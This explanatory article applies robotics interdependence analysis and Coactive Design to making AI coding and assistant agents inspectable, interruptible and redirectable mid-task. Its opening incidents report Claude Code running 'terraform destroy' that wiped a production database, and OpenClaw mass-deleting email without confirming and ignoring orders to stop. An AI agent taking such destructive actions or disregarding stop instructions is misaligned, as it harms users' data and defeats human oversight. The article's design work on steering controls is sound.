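# Designing AI agents that can be steered mid-task, using interdependence analysis from robotics

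## What is mid-task steering, and why look to robotics for it?

Mid-task steering means inspecting, interrupting or redirecting a software agent while it is working on a task. A software agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has it carried out and reads the result. It might repair a program, move a website to a new host or clear out a mailbox. The person who set the task often notices or learns something while the agent works, so designers have to decide at which points that person can intervene.

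Roboticists faced this problem earlier, with machines that could do part of a job alone but not all of it. One of their answers is interdependence analysis, a method for working out what an operator and a semi-autonomous robot must be able to observe, predict and influence in each other at each step of a task. It is part of a design approach that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues described in *Coactive Design* (2014) and tried in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

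### A run that went wrong halfway

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a second website onto Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds and deletes servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of everything it has built. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that this file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and started building everything again. That included the infrastructure of his live course platform, because he had put both sites into one Terraform setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

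In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explained that the plan called for about a hundred new resources, when he had expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission checks, so it was already carrying out the plan while he was still trying to understand it. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much, and it answered correctly. Then he told it instead to find the duplicates, show him the list, delete only the duplicates and leave production alone.

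Up to this point the steering had worked. While the agent was deleting duplicates, Grigorev fetched an archive with the state file from the old computer and pointed the agent to it, wrongly thinking the clean-up was over. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, so Terraform's list now described the live course platform. The agent had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one by one, and proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything on the list, as cleaner and simpler. Grigorev found this logical and let it run. The command removed the network, the load balancers, a database with two and a half years of student submissions, and the automatic backups. Amazon had a copy that he could not see from his account, and restored it about 24 hours later.

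The trouble started with a small setup mistake on a new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) attributed the loss. But Grigorev had caught that mistake, and if the newer state file had still been in place, the destroy command should have removed only duplicates. Before the command ran, he needed to see that the state file had changed, foresee what the command would delete as a result, and have a chance to block the command or limit it to the duplicates. He arguably had that chance, since he had stopped the same agent earlier that evening, but nothing on his screen gave him a reason to use it.

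A few days before, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, had the reverse of Grigorev's problem. She could see that she needed to stop her agent, but she couldn't do it from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the agent, an AI assistant called OpenClaw, began mass-deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. Her messages ordering it to stop had no effect, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it. By her own account in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine.

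### The agent's loop and the places to steer it

The language model in an agent only produces output. An ordinary program called the harness runs the model's actions, keeps its record and passes on messages from people, so a person could intervene through the harness between one action and the next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as such a harness, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a similar arrangement for the coding agent Codex.

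In each pass through the loop, the harness sends the model the user's request and the record so far. The model's reply may contain tool calls, each an instruction for the harness to do one thing, such as run a command or edit a file. The harness carries out each call, adds the result to the record, and sends the longer record back to the model, which replies again. Anthropic calls each round trip a turn. Turns continue automatically until the model replies without a tool call, which ends the loop. A quick question may need one or two turns, while a large job can chain dozens of tool calls.

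This cycle doesn't require a person, but whoever builds the harness can add one because every action passes through the harness. It can show a tool call before running it, wait for approval, or insert a new message into the record before the model's next reply. Three kinds of places matter for steering.

An *inspection point* is a place in a task where a person can see the state of the work and what the agent intends to do next. Terraform's plan could have served as one, since it listed the hundred resources before any of them existed. But with the permission checks off, the agent went from the plan to creating the resources without pausing, so Grigorev was reading about actions already under way.

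An *interruption point* is a place where the agent can stop and leave things in a known state. Users may be able to interrupt the agent's loop at any point, as Anthropic's glossary states, but not every interruption leaves things in a known state. When Grigorev cancelled the first build, some resources already existed, and he had to find out which ones. If he had stopped the agent between the plan and the build, he would have had nothing to sort out. Killing every process on a computer, as Yue did, interrupts an agent but doesn't guarantee that the work is left in a known state.

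A *redirection point* is a point in a task where a person can change the goal, the plan or the next action and let the work continue. Grigorev's order to delete only the duplicates was a sensible redirection. It failed later, when the agent switched to a method that could not distinguish duplicates from production once the state file had changed.

### Supervisory control and its critics

Engineers were studying how people supervise partly independent machines well before language models existed. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) go back to a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea robots, in which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed two lasting ideas. Under *supervisory control*, a person assigns tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them, and ideally the machines finish without further help. *Levels of automation* rank how much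 the machine does alone. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale fits software agents fairly well, but it doesn't account for what an approval prompt shows the user. Grigorev's agent worked at something like level 7 because its permission checks were off, and turning them on would have moved it to about level 5. The harness would then have asked him to approve the destroy command, and he would probably have said yes, because he had read the agent's reasoning and agreed with it. The prompt would have helped only if it had also shown him what was now on Terraform's list.

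Johnson and colleagues make a similar general complaint, that dividing a job into tasks and assigning them treats the tasks as independent. Their 2014 article cites a remark by the organisation theorists March, Simon and Guetzkow that an assignment problem, taken literally, leaves no coordination to be done. In practice, automating one subtask also changes the remaining work, because somebody must now know what the machine did, when it finished and whether the result is fit to build on. Later schemes such as adjustable autonomy let the division shift while the machine is running, but the designer must then work out what to adjust, when to adjust it and how each change affects everything else.

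Their 2011 article adds several objections. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole missions. Sheridan himself commented that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The ranking is also unreliable. A computer that only fetches options sits low on the scale, yet it has much of the power if it filters them and the person has no other source. For mid-task steering, the most important objection concerns level 6. Its original description has the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the accompanying model assumes a watchful supervisor without including a stop function.

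A single scale also blurs the difference between what a machine can do without help and how free it is to act without permission, a distinction Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues draw in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. NASA let its early Mars rovers do less on their own than they could, which wasted ability. Giving a machine more freedom than its ability warrants is over-trust. Even when the two are in balance, a capable machine is hard to work with if it gives no sign of what it is doing. The same article reports that a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, unanimously found the definitions of levels irrelevant to the department's real problems and recommended that it abandon the debate over them. Bradshaw and Johnson helped write the article, so it isn't independent support for their approach, but the task force reached its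 own conclusion.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the levels of automation in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, citing their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies. More automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If the effect holds, it is worth knowing how much a machine does alone, even if the level of automation leaves out other information.

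Researchers dispute whether the effect holds outside the laboratory. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning report that only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students, and they find little sign of the effect in those four. In their own experiment, licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator had better awareness with more automation. Wickens and colleagues reply that this did not properly test the effect, because a valve in the plant failed while the automated assistant kept working, and because the experiment did not measure routine performance. The objection seems fair, since the effect concerns people whose automation has failed. But Wickens and colleagues also concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they leave open whether the effect holds there.

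David Kaber, an industrial engineer who has long worked on these scales, defends them on practical grounds. Jamieson and Skraaning report his argument that levels are handy, that designers have nothing better, and that the standards body SAE has adopted a version for automated driving. They reply that several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit an ordered scale. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, proposes a compromise in which designers use levels for the first concept of a system and Coactive Design for its detailed design and testing. That division also makes sense for software agents, because a level gives designers a rough idea of how much damage an unnoticed failure could do, but not what to put on the screen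 before a destroy command runs.

### Dependence and interdependence

Coactive Design starts from the relationships between the parties, and it defines its terms more narrowly than everyday usage does. Johnson and colleagues define *capacity* as all the inherent knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that an entity needs to perform an activity competently by itself. A robot that can find the refrigerator and pick up a can of soda still lacks the capacity to fetch one if its battery will not last the trip. *Dependence* and independence do not yet involve another party. An entity is dependent when it lacks a required capacity in a given context, and independent when it has all of them.

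*Interdependence* is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage the dependencies in their joint activity. Joint activity is work in which what each party does depends, over a sustained period, on what the others do. The relationships are complementary in the strict sense that the parts must fit each other, as the two halves of a railway coupling must. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) compare playing a piece of music as a solo with playing it as a duet. The notes don't change, but each player in the duet must also keep together with the other.

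Some of these relationships are *hard*, meaning the work cannot be done without the other party's help. Others are *soft*, meaning help is optional but makes the work more reliable or efficient. Progress reports, warnings and remarks that something unexpected has happened are all soft. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how they handle soft interdependence, though they offer this as an observation, not a measurement. Grigorev's run had both kinds. Only he could fetch the state file from the old computer, so his help was a hard requirement for any comparison with it. The agent's advice to keep the two sites apart was soft because he was free to ignore it.

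Remedying one dependency tends to create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog for navigation. The person then needs a way to control where the dog leads, a dependency that exists only because they need the dog. A designer who addresses only the first dependency leaves the person without a means of control, such as a harness.

Something similar happened with the archive. The state file was missing at first, and Grigorev fixed that by bringing it over. This created two new needs. The agent needed to be told clearly that the file was only for comparison, and Grigorev needed to find out what the agent had done with it. Neither happened, and the database was lost as a result.

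### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues sort what such relationships require under three headings, and each of them runs in both directions.

*Observability* means letting others observe the relevant aspects of one's status and one's knowledge of the team, task and environment. It also means being able to observe and interpret others' signals. *Predictability* means acting consistently enough that others can reasonably rely on one's actions when considering their own, and taking their actions into account when planning. *Directability* means being able to direct others' behaviour and be directed by them. This includes commands, role assignments, suggestions, and warnings given in the expectation that they will change what the other does.

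The direction from machine to person is the familiar one. The other is easy to forget, and Grigorev's evening supplies cases of both:

| | What the person needs from the agent | What the agent needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A sign that the state file now lists the live platform | Word that the archive describes production and is for comparison only |
| Predictability | A list of what the destroy command will delete, before it runs | No new files in the middle of a clean-up, or notice that they are coming |
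| Directability | A way to hold the command or limit it to duplicates | A hearing for warnings, such as the advice to keep the two sites apart |

The right-hand column makes the person's interface part of the design work. Grigorev told Rootly that his mistake was mentioning the archive before he had checked that the clean-up was finished. That mistake would have been harder to make if the harness had displayed "still deleting, 14 items left".

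Johnson and Vera argue that more capable machines need more support for working with people. They cite advanced airliners, which typically demand longer pilot training than their predecessors. One example from aviation doesn't settle the matter for software. Still, a weak agent that fails at its second command needs little steering, whereas Grigorev's agent was competent enough to unpack an archive and choose a faster method while he was busy elsewhere.

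Johnson and colleagues say that a design should provide enough of each of the three properties to support the relationships it has to support, rather than maximise or minimise them. This does not require showing everything or asking about everything, and too much information can be as big a problem as too little. For example, a line about a replaced state file is no use in the middle of several hundred lines of routine output. The sufficient amount differs from step to step, so their method uses a table to rate each step separately.

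## How is an interdependence analysis carried out?

The table is central to a process that starts with a description of the task and ends with a working control. Johnson and colleagues divide this process into three parts. During *identification*, designers fill in the table and work out what each useful relationship requires. During *selection and implementation*, they choose and build mechanisms that meet those requirements, such as a display or a way to correct a plan. During *evaluation of change*, they check how each new mechanism affects the rest of the system, and they often return to the table as a result.

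### Filling in the table

Designers first need to know who will take part, what each party can do and what conditions to expect. They then break the task into steps, as in ordinary task analysis, until each step is small enough for a single rating to describe it fairly. "Fetch a soda" is too coarse, because a robot might drive to the refrigerator easily but fail to recognise the can.

The designers list the required capacities next to each step. A step may require sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and each of these gets its own row because a helper can often supply one capacity but not the others. For example, a person at a remote screen can't pick up the can, but could probably identify the right one.

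The remaining columns are for the parties. One party is the *performer*, which does the step, and every other party is a *supporter*, which could assist. The designers then swap the roles and rate everything again. For a person and a robot, one pair of columns covers the robot performing with the person's support, and the other covers the reverse. Each row therefore has four cells, or nine with a third party. By swapping the roles, designers learn whether the person could take over a step and what support the person would then need from the machine, though the swap is easy to skip when the machine is supposed to do the work.

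Each cell gets one of four colours. The same colour has a different meaning in the two kinds of column:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Help could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it alone, but not with full reliability | Help could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute, but needs help | Help is required |
| Red | Cannot do it | Can give no help |

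In examples from Johnson and colleagues, a robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is yellow as a performer, and a person who could identify the mug for it is yellow as a supporter. A robot that can lift 50 pounds is orange as a performer for anything heavier, and whoever lifts the other end is orange as a supporter. A robot that can quickly work out the shortest route is green as a supporter, because a person could find a route without it but might take longer.

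A supporter's colour therefore describes what the help would achieve, not how well the supporter could do the step alone, which the other half of the table covers.

The designers then look for useful combinations. If the performer is orange, somebody has to supply what is missing, so the relationship is hard. If the performer and a supporter are both yellow, help is optional but could prevent failures. If both are green, their abilities overlap, and one may be able to save the other time. A yellow performer with only red supporters is the combination to worry about, because nobody can help when that step goes wrong. The designers must then make the performer itself more reliable, find another performer or accept the risk.

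The table sets out the possible relationships, and designers choose which ones to support. They also have to update their ratings as the system develops. A remote operator can't help interpret an obstacle until somebody has built a camera display that shows it, so the operator's cell may start out red and turn yellow once the display works.

### The robot and the cardboard cat

Johnson and colleagues demonstrate the method on earlier work by the roboticist Terrence Fong, who let a robot ask its operator questions while it drove. In *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur describe an office test where they put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The robot stopped when its sonar detected an obstacle. It sent the operator a camera image with the question "Can I drive through?", the operator answered yes, and the robot drove on.

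Fong, Thorpe and Baur explain in *Robot as Partner* that, without the question, the robot would have had three poor choices. It could wait for the path to clear, which might never happen. It could look for a way round, which might waste a lot of time and power. Or it could carry on and risk damage.

The step here is avoiding obstacles. Johnson and colleagues rate the robot as able to do it, but not fully reliable at interpreting whether an obstacle is passable, and they rate the person as able to improve that reliability. The other ratings below are illustrative:

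| Capacity | Robot performs | Person supports | Person performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Interpret whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Choose a path | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| Drive | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |

In the left half, the robot could finish the drive alone, and the person's most valuable help is with interpretation. In the right half, the person drives by remote control and needs the robot for both movement and sensing, because they see the room only through its camera. Handing the whole job to the person to fix one unreliable capacity would therefore create two hard dependencies.

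If the designers decide to support the person's help with interpretation, they then have to write down what that relationship requires: who must observe what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom.

The person can't interpret an obstacle without seeing it, so the robot has to make it observable. The person's answer is useless unless it changes what the robot does, so the robot has to be directable at that point. The person also has to be able to rely on the robot to ask before it goes on. Otherwise they would have to watch the whole drive in case it met an obstacle it was unsure about, and the question would save them very little work.

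That last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Fong and colleagues say that the robot must be able to detect its own limitations and decide whether to ask for help. If it mistakes a glass door for open space and nothing in its readings conflicts with that, it won't ask. A designer could add a row to the table for recognising uncertainty. The person might well be red as a supporter in that row, since they can't answer a question they never receive.

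The designers choose a mechanism only at this stage. Fong used a handheld computer that displayed the image with a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was uncertain, and the answer determined what the robot did next. Johnson and colleagues' main test for a mechanism is whether it is sufficient. They judge that this one was, but note that other designs could have met the same requirements. They also favour mechanisms that serve several relationships. For instance, a regular progress report can show a person both how the work is going and when it has finished.

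The person's rating depends on who they are. Fong's system stored a profile for each type of user, with scores for expertise and for how accurately they were likely to answer. An expert scored 100 for accuracy and an untrained novice scored 30. The question about driving through an obstacle required an accuracy of 50, and a request to disable the collision safeguards required 100. A table with a single column for "the person" would hide this difference, so designers may need separate columns for experts and novices.

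### Checking what the question changed

Once the robot can ask for help, it also depends on somebody noticing the question and answering it well. The ability to ask creates this dependency, much as having a guide dog creates the need to control it. For *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) watched eight volunteers use the system for about an hour each, and triggered some of the questions artificially, for example by feeding the robot false temperature readings.

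A small indicator blinked when the robot had a question. The volunteer had to notice it, stop driving, click to open the question and enter an answer. Some volunteers stopped right away to answer each question, while others put off answering when the driving was difficult. Some questions expired before anybody saw them.

The robot repeated other questions too often. The battery's voltage fluctuated during sharp turns, so the robot kept asking about low power after the volunteer had answered. One volunteer began to assume that a blinking light meant the same question again and ignored it. Another volunteer answered a temperature question by setting the safety limit very high so that the robot would stop asking, which weakened the robot's protection.

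The image also had a fault. Fong and colleagues had assumed that a forward-facing picture would make clear what the robot was asking about, but one volunteer couldn't tell what the robot would be driving through. They suggest marking the detected obstacle or the intended route on the image. The table's requirement that "the person must see the obstacle" should therefore be more specific: the person must see which obstacle the robot means and where it proposes to go.

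With only eight volunteers, the study can't establish how common these problems are, and it relied on observation and interviews rather than measures of performance. But it does show that a mechanism can meet every requirement on the designer's list and still cause trouble elsewhere. A second pass through the table for Fong's robot would need a row for noticing the question, with the person as performer. The robot could support that step by marking urgent questions and not repeating a question it has just asked.

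### Joint activity graphs

The later version of the tool adds a *joint activity graph*, a diagram that breaks an activity into smaller activities. Unlike a list of rows, the graph shows which steps must come first, which can run side by side, and what one step has to pass to the next. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the Florida institute where Johnson and Bradshaw developed Coactive Design, turns the graph into a formal structure that software can execute.

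Each activity in the graph has five parts, written (*J*, *s*, *I*, *O*, *B*). *J* is the set of the activity's children, which are smaller activities. The synthesis function *s* combines the children's results into one result for the whole activity. *I* and *O* are the activity's inputs and outputs. *B* is the set of bindings, which record where each piece of information comes from and where it goes.

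For the cardboard cat, the activity might be "get past the obstacle". Its input is the obstacle's position, and its output is whether the robot got past. Its child activities are taking an image, interpreting it and driving accordingly. One binding passes the image from the first child to the second, and another passes the interpretation from the second to the third. The synthesis function returns success only if all three children succeed.

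Both bindings stay inside the robot if it does everything, but they cross between the parties if the person does the interpreting. The image must then reach the person (the observability requirement), and the verdict must get back to the robot (the directability requirement). A designer can therefore find many of the requirements by looking for bindings that cross between parties. The need for the robot to ask reliably is less visible in the graph, because it concerns when the image is sent rather than what is sent.

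Two choices give four basic ways to combine the children. Either all of them must succeed or one success is enough, and they run either in order or at the same time:

| | All must succeed | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Take the image, interpret it, then drive | Let the robot interpret the image, and ask the person only if it is unsure |
| At the same time | Drive while monitoring the temperature | Look for a way round while the person studies the image |

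In the bottom-right arrangement, the person may answer while the robot is already on its way round. Somebody then has to stop the detour, and the robot has to be in a state from which it can return. The other arrangements may not need this control. Making the two attempts one after the other avoids the problem but takes longer when the first one fails.

According to *Interdependence design principles in practice*, the graph describes the alternatives open to a team, not a single plan, and a separate program decides who does what as the team works. The graph deliberately leaves out these assignments, so it can stay in use when a team member drops out or a better helper becomes available.

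### Tracing routes through a task

The graph supplies the rows of the later table, and a workflow section shows how the work could move through them. A workflow is a route from the first row to the last that specifies who does the work and who helps at each row. Each row's output has to reach whoever handles the next. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* includes such a table for crossing rough terrain in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, with the viable workflows next to the ratings.

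Fong's robot had at least three ways to get past the cat. It could do everything itself, ask the person to interpret the image, or let the person drive. If it asked and got no answer in time, it switched to making the decision itself. That seems reasonable for a slow robot and a piece of cardboard, but it would be a bad rule for a command like Grigorev's "terraform destroy", where the agent should leave the database alone if no one answers.

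Collision avoidance in aircraft shows why designers need to trace whole routes. The job has four steps: detect the other aircraft, judge whether it is a threat, choose a manoeuvre and fly it. On airliners, a system called TCAS handles the first three. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if one is on a collision course, tells the pilot to climb or descend. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre.

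Suppose a nearby glider has no transponder. TCAS can't detect it, but the pilot may see it through the window. A designer who rated only the detection row would colour the automation yellow as performer and the pilot yellow as supporter, and might conclude that the pilot will spot any aircraft TCAS misses.

But the pilot has no way to enter the glider into TCAS, so the route in which the pilot detects the aircraft and the automation judges the threat fails after the first step. If TCAS then issues an instruction to descend to avoid another aircraft, that instruction doesn't account for the glider. The pilot's knowledge can affect the outcome only if the pilot takes over the decision.

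With four steps and two possible performers for each, there are 16 ways to divide the work. Because of the missing input, the automation cannot judge a threat that the pilot detected or choose a manoeuvre for a threat that the pilot judged, which leaves eight ways. The pilot can still choose a climb and have the autopilot fly it, because the autopilot accepts that kind of instruction.

A designer could repair the broken routes by giving the pilot a way to mark the glider, but entering its position would take the pilot's attention in the last seconds before a possible collision. It may be better to leave the routes broken and make it easy for the pilot to take over. Either choice is defensible once the designer has seen the break. The detection row doesn't show it, because both parties do have the abilities listed there.

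### How errors add up along a route

A route also shows how small risks build up. Suppose a task has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and a failure at any step ruins the task. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The route would fail about two times in five, even though each cell in the table would look only slightly worse than green.

If a helper catches and corrects 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole route about 90% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but gains like this are why optional help can be worth designing for even when the machine can do every step alone.

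Help is also much more useful at some steps than at others. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 70% of the time, the route succeeds about 64% of the time. Placing the same helper at the weak step would raise that to about 86%, while placing it at a strong step would add about half a percentage point. A designer with limited time should therefore find the weak steps before adding a check to every row.

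A second route can help too. If two independent routes each succeed 60% of the time, at least one succeeds about 84% of the time. But someone has to notice that the first has failed, and the failure has to leave the second still possible. A robot may get another try after misjudging its grip on a can, but an agent may not get one after deleting a database.

All of these calculations assume that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. If a single wrong belief about the robot's position causes failures at all ten steps, those failures tend to occur in the same runs, and the route could succeed more than 60% of the time. But a helper who relies on the performer's explanation may repeat its mistake, as Grigorev did when he found the agent's case for the destroy command logical. The 80% catch rate would then be far too high. The calculations also leave out the helper's own mistakes,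 such as telling a robot to drive through something solid.

The colours can't provide the numbers for such a calculation because they are ordinal judgements, which rank cases without measuring the distance between them. Yellow covers both a step that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails every third time, and two analysts may disagree about where yellow begins.

Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) turn the colours into scores (3 for green, 2 for yellow, 1 for orange and 0 for red) and add them up for each member of a simulated team exploring a maze. Two performers can have the same total without being interchangeable in a team that needs tokens. The "collector" and the "neutral" agent both score 9, but the collector can gather tokens without help and is poor at helping teammates, while the neutral agent is fully able to help teammates but can't gather tokens at all.

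The scores fit the supporter columns even less well. In those columns, green means that help would improve efficiency and orange means that the step requires it, so a supporter gets three points for saving a little time but only one for providing indispensable help. To find out how likely a route is to succeed, designers have to count failures at each step, in tests or in use, and can use the colours to decide where to start.

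## What controls did a robotics team build from the analysis?

Johnson and colleagues used the method to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a software competition that DARPA held in June 2013. Their team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), won. Each team operated a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. The robot had to walk over rough ground, get into a car and drive it, and pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Each task came in five versions, with 30 minutes per attempt. DARPA varied details such as object positions and valve resistance, and kept them secret until the competition.

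The operator worked remotely and knew the robot's surroundings only from data on a screen. DARPA imposed a network delay of at least 500 milliseconds and restricted how much data the teams could send, to encourage autonomous robots. The IHMC team chose to keep the operator closely involved and accept the penalty for using more data.

### From the table to the division of work

The team drew up an interdependence analysis table for picking up the hose. Four of the capacities in it led to quite different decisions:

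| Capacity | Who could supply it | What the team decided |
|---|---|---|
| Keep balance while stepping | The robot, with almost no useful help from the operator | Leave it to the robot and make the walking software reliable |
| Recognise the hose | The operator, easily | Write no recognition software |
| Position the hand for the grasp | Either of them, neither with full reliability | Let both do it, and let each help the other |
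| Check the grasp | The operator only | Give the operator a view from which the grasp is visible |

With a half-second delay, a robot can begin to fall before the operator sees that anything is wrong. Nobody could rescue it if its own balancing failed, so the team put a large share of its effort into the walking software.

The operator still decided where the robot walked. The team's final technical report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, 2017), describes a ring that the operator dragged to the destination. The interface then drew the footsteps and coloured them by risk, based on their slope and their distance from the previous step. The operator could adjust the whole path or a single footstep before the robot moved.

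By contrast, the team left recognising the hose to the operator. They could have written software for it, but Johnson and colleagues judged that the software would never be as reliable as a person. They had only nine months to prepare, and this decision freed time for other work. It also meant that the robot now depended on the operator to tell it where the hose was.

### Virtual objects that showed the robot's errors

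The team's interface displayed a three-dimensional model of the scene, built from the robot's sensor data. One half of the screen showed the live video within this model, and the other half let the operator look at the model from any angle. The operator needed the second view to check the grasp, because the robot's hand covered the hose while picking it up from the table. The operator changed the angle an average of 34 times per hose run.

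The operator showed the robot where the hose was by placing a yellow virtual hose over the real one. The robot could then use the hose's position to plan where to stand and how to reach.

The virtual hose also exposed mistakes in the robot's estimate of its own position. The interface used that estimate to draw the scene, so when the estimate drifted, the virtual hose no longer lined up with the real hose in the sensor data. The operator could see the gap and drag the virtual hose back into place. This made the robot's estimate both observable and directable. The team used the virtual hose in all five hose runs and adjusted it 34 times after first placing it. Johnson and colleagues think that uncorrected deviations could easily have caused errors or made the task impossible.

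Corrections also had to work despite the network delay. A command such as "put the hand 30 centimetres in front of the pelvis" refers to a different place if the pelvis has moved since the operator last saw it. According to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, the computers at both ends stored recent pelvis positions under matching identifiers, so each command could refer to the position the operator had seen and stay exact even if the robot had since moved.

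Showing errors became more important when the team moved to a physical Atlas for the next stage of the competition, later in 2013. The manufacturer had calibrated the arm's joint sensors only crudely, so the arm on the screen was not quite where the real arm was. The team kept the laser's measurements of the robot's own body on the display instead of removing them, so the operator could see the error by comparing the measured arm with the position reported by the joint sensors.

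### Virtual arms that turned red

Atlas's simulated arms had six joints each and a limited reach, and an operator could not easily tell which hand positions were possible, so the team added virtual arms. The operator dragged a virtual hand to the desired position, and the software calculated the joint angles that would bring the robot's hand there. Before the robot moved, the software drew the resulting arm in green if the position was possible and in red if it was not.

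The operator used the virtual arms for 99% of arm commands in the five hose runs. For the other 1%, the operator set the angles of individual joints directly, which is slower and harder. But Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five runs would have failed without direct joint control. A designer who looked only at how often operators used each control might have removed it.

A similar case came up in the driving task, when the car left the road in a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The team's automatic method for shifting into reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what had gone wrong and shifted into reverse another way.

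### Three versions of a script

The team also tried to automate part of the hose task, and its first attempt made the system worse. The operator performed the grasp and lift once while the software recorded each command in a script, which the robot could then repeat by itself. The commands were defined relative to an object such as the hose, so the script could still work when the hose was somewhere else.

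In the first version, the script ran from beginning to end, even if the hand missed the hose. After what Johnson and colleagues call "many frustrating failures", the team went back to the interdependence analysis table. It showed that only the operator could check the robot's grasp, and the script had left the operator no opportunity to do so.

The second version played the script one step at a time and displayed each action before the robot performed it. The operator could now check the grasp and stop if it was bad. But the robot still didn't position its hand reliably, and the operator couldn't correct the position within the script. After a failure, the operator had to abandon the script and record a new one.

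In the third version, the operator could change, repeat or skip the next action. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition explains that each recorded command appeared on the screen as if the operator had just created it. The operator could adjust a scripted hand position during the run with the same virtual arm used for manual control, without learning a separate editing tool. The operator could also step backwards to repeat earlier commands, but this didn't undo their effects, so a hose that had fallen off the table would still be on the floor.

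The first version had no inspection points. The second added inspection and interruption points, which let the operator discover a bad grasp but not repair it. Only the third had redirection points, and the team took that version to the competition.

The five hose runs used 50 scripts, about ten per run, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check the result and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts still failed at their tasks, and the team recovered from all eight failures by retrying, adjusting or using another approach.

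Those recoveries mattered a great deal. A script that fails 8 times in 50 succeeds 84% of the time. If failures were independent and each one ended the run, a run of ten scripts would succeed only about 17% of the time (0.84^10). The team instead scored 19 of the 20 available points on the hose task, losing the other point in a run where the robot fell and ended up under the table.

The figures don't show how much each control contributed. Some of the nine pauses may have been unnecessary, and the team didn't run the competition tasks with the two earlier versions for comparison. The operators had also practised intensively. Still, each failure of the earlier versions led the team to a specific control that was missing.

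### Pause, correct and resume

A script replays a fixed list of commands, so it can't look for an object or choose a route. After the competition's final in 2015, the team built longer behaviours that could. One of them, for picking up balls from the floor, combined smaller behaviours such as turning on the laser, walking to a place and grasping. The Atlas robot could complete the whole job alone.

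The team kept the operator's controls while increasing the robot's autonomy. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition describes a "coactive layer" in every behaviour, which showed the operator what the robot was doing and what it planned to do next. If the operator noticed a misplaced footstep in the robot's plan, they could pause the behaviour, move that footstep and resume from the same point.

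The operator could also help before anything went wrong. If the robot was searching a cluttered room for an object the operator could already see, the operator could point it out or narrow the search area. The robot would then work out how to grasp it. This is soft interdependence, since the robot might have found the object anyway. The team says these controls increased the operator's trust and made the work faster and more reliable, but gives no measurements to support this.

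A developer still had to decide in advance which information to send and which corrections to accept. In a doctoral dissertation from the same laboratory, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert (2026) recalls that programmers wrote the behaviours of 2016 to 2019 directly in code. Hand and foot positions were numbers in that code, and every adjustment to a behaviour meant editing it. An operator could correct a footstep during one run, but needed a programmer to prevent the same mistake in the next.

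### What the door analysis found

By 2023 the laboratory had an interface that let operators create and change a behaviour while the robot was running. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (Calvert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes its use with a humanoid called Nadia. The operator built a list of actions and saw each hand position as a semi-transparent hand in the scene. The robot could run the list automatically or perform only the selected action. The same program offered direct remote control, so the operator could take over without switching tools.

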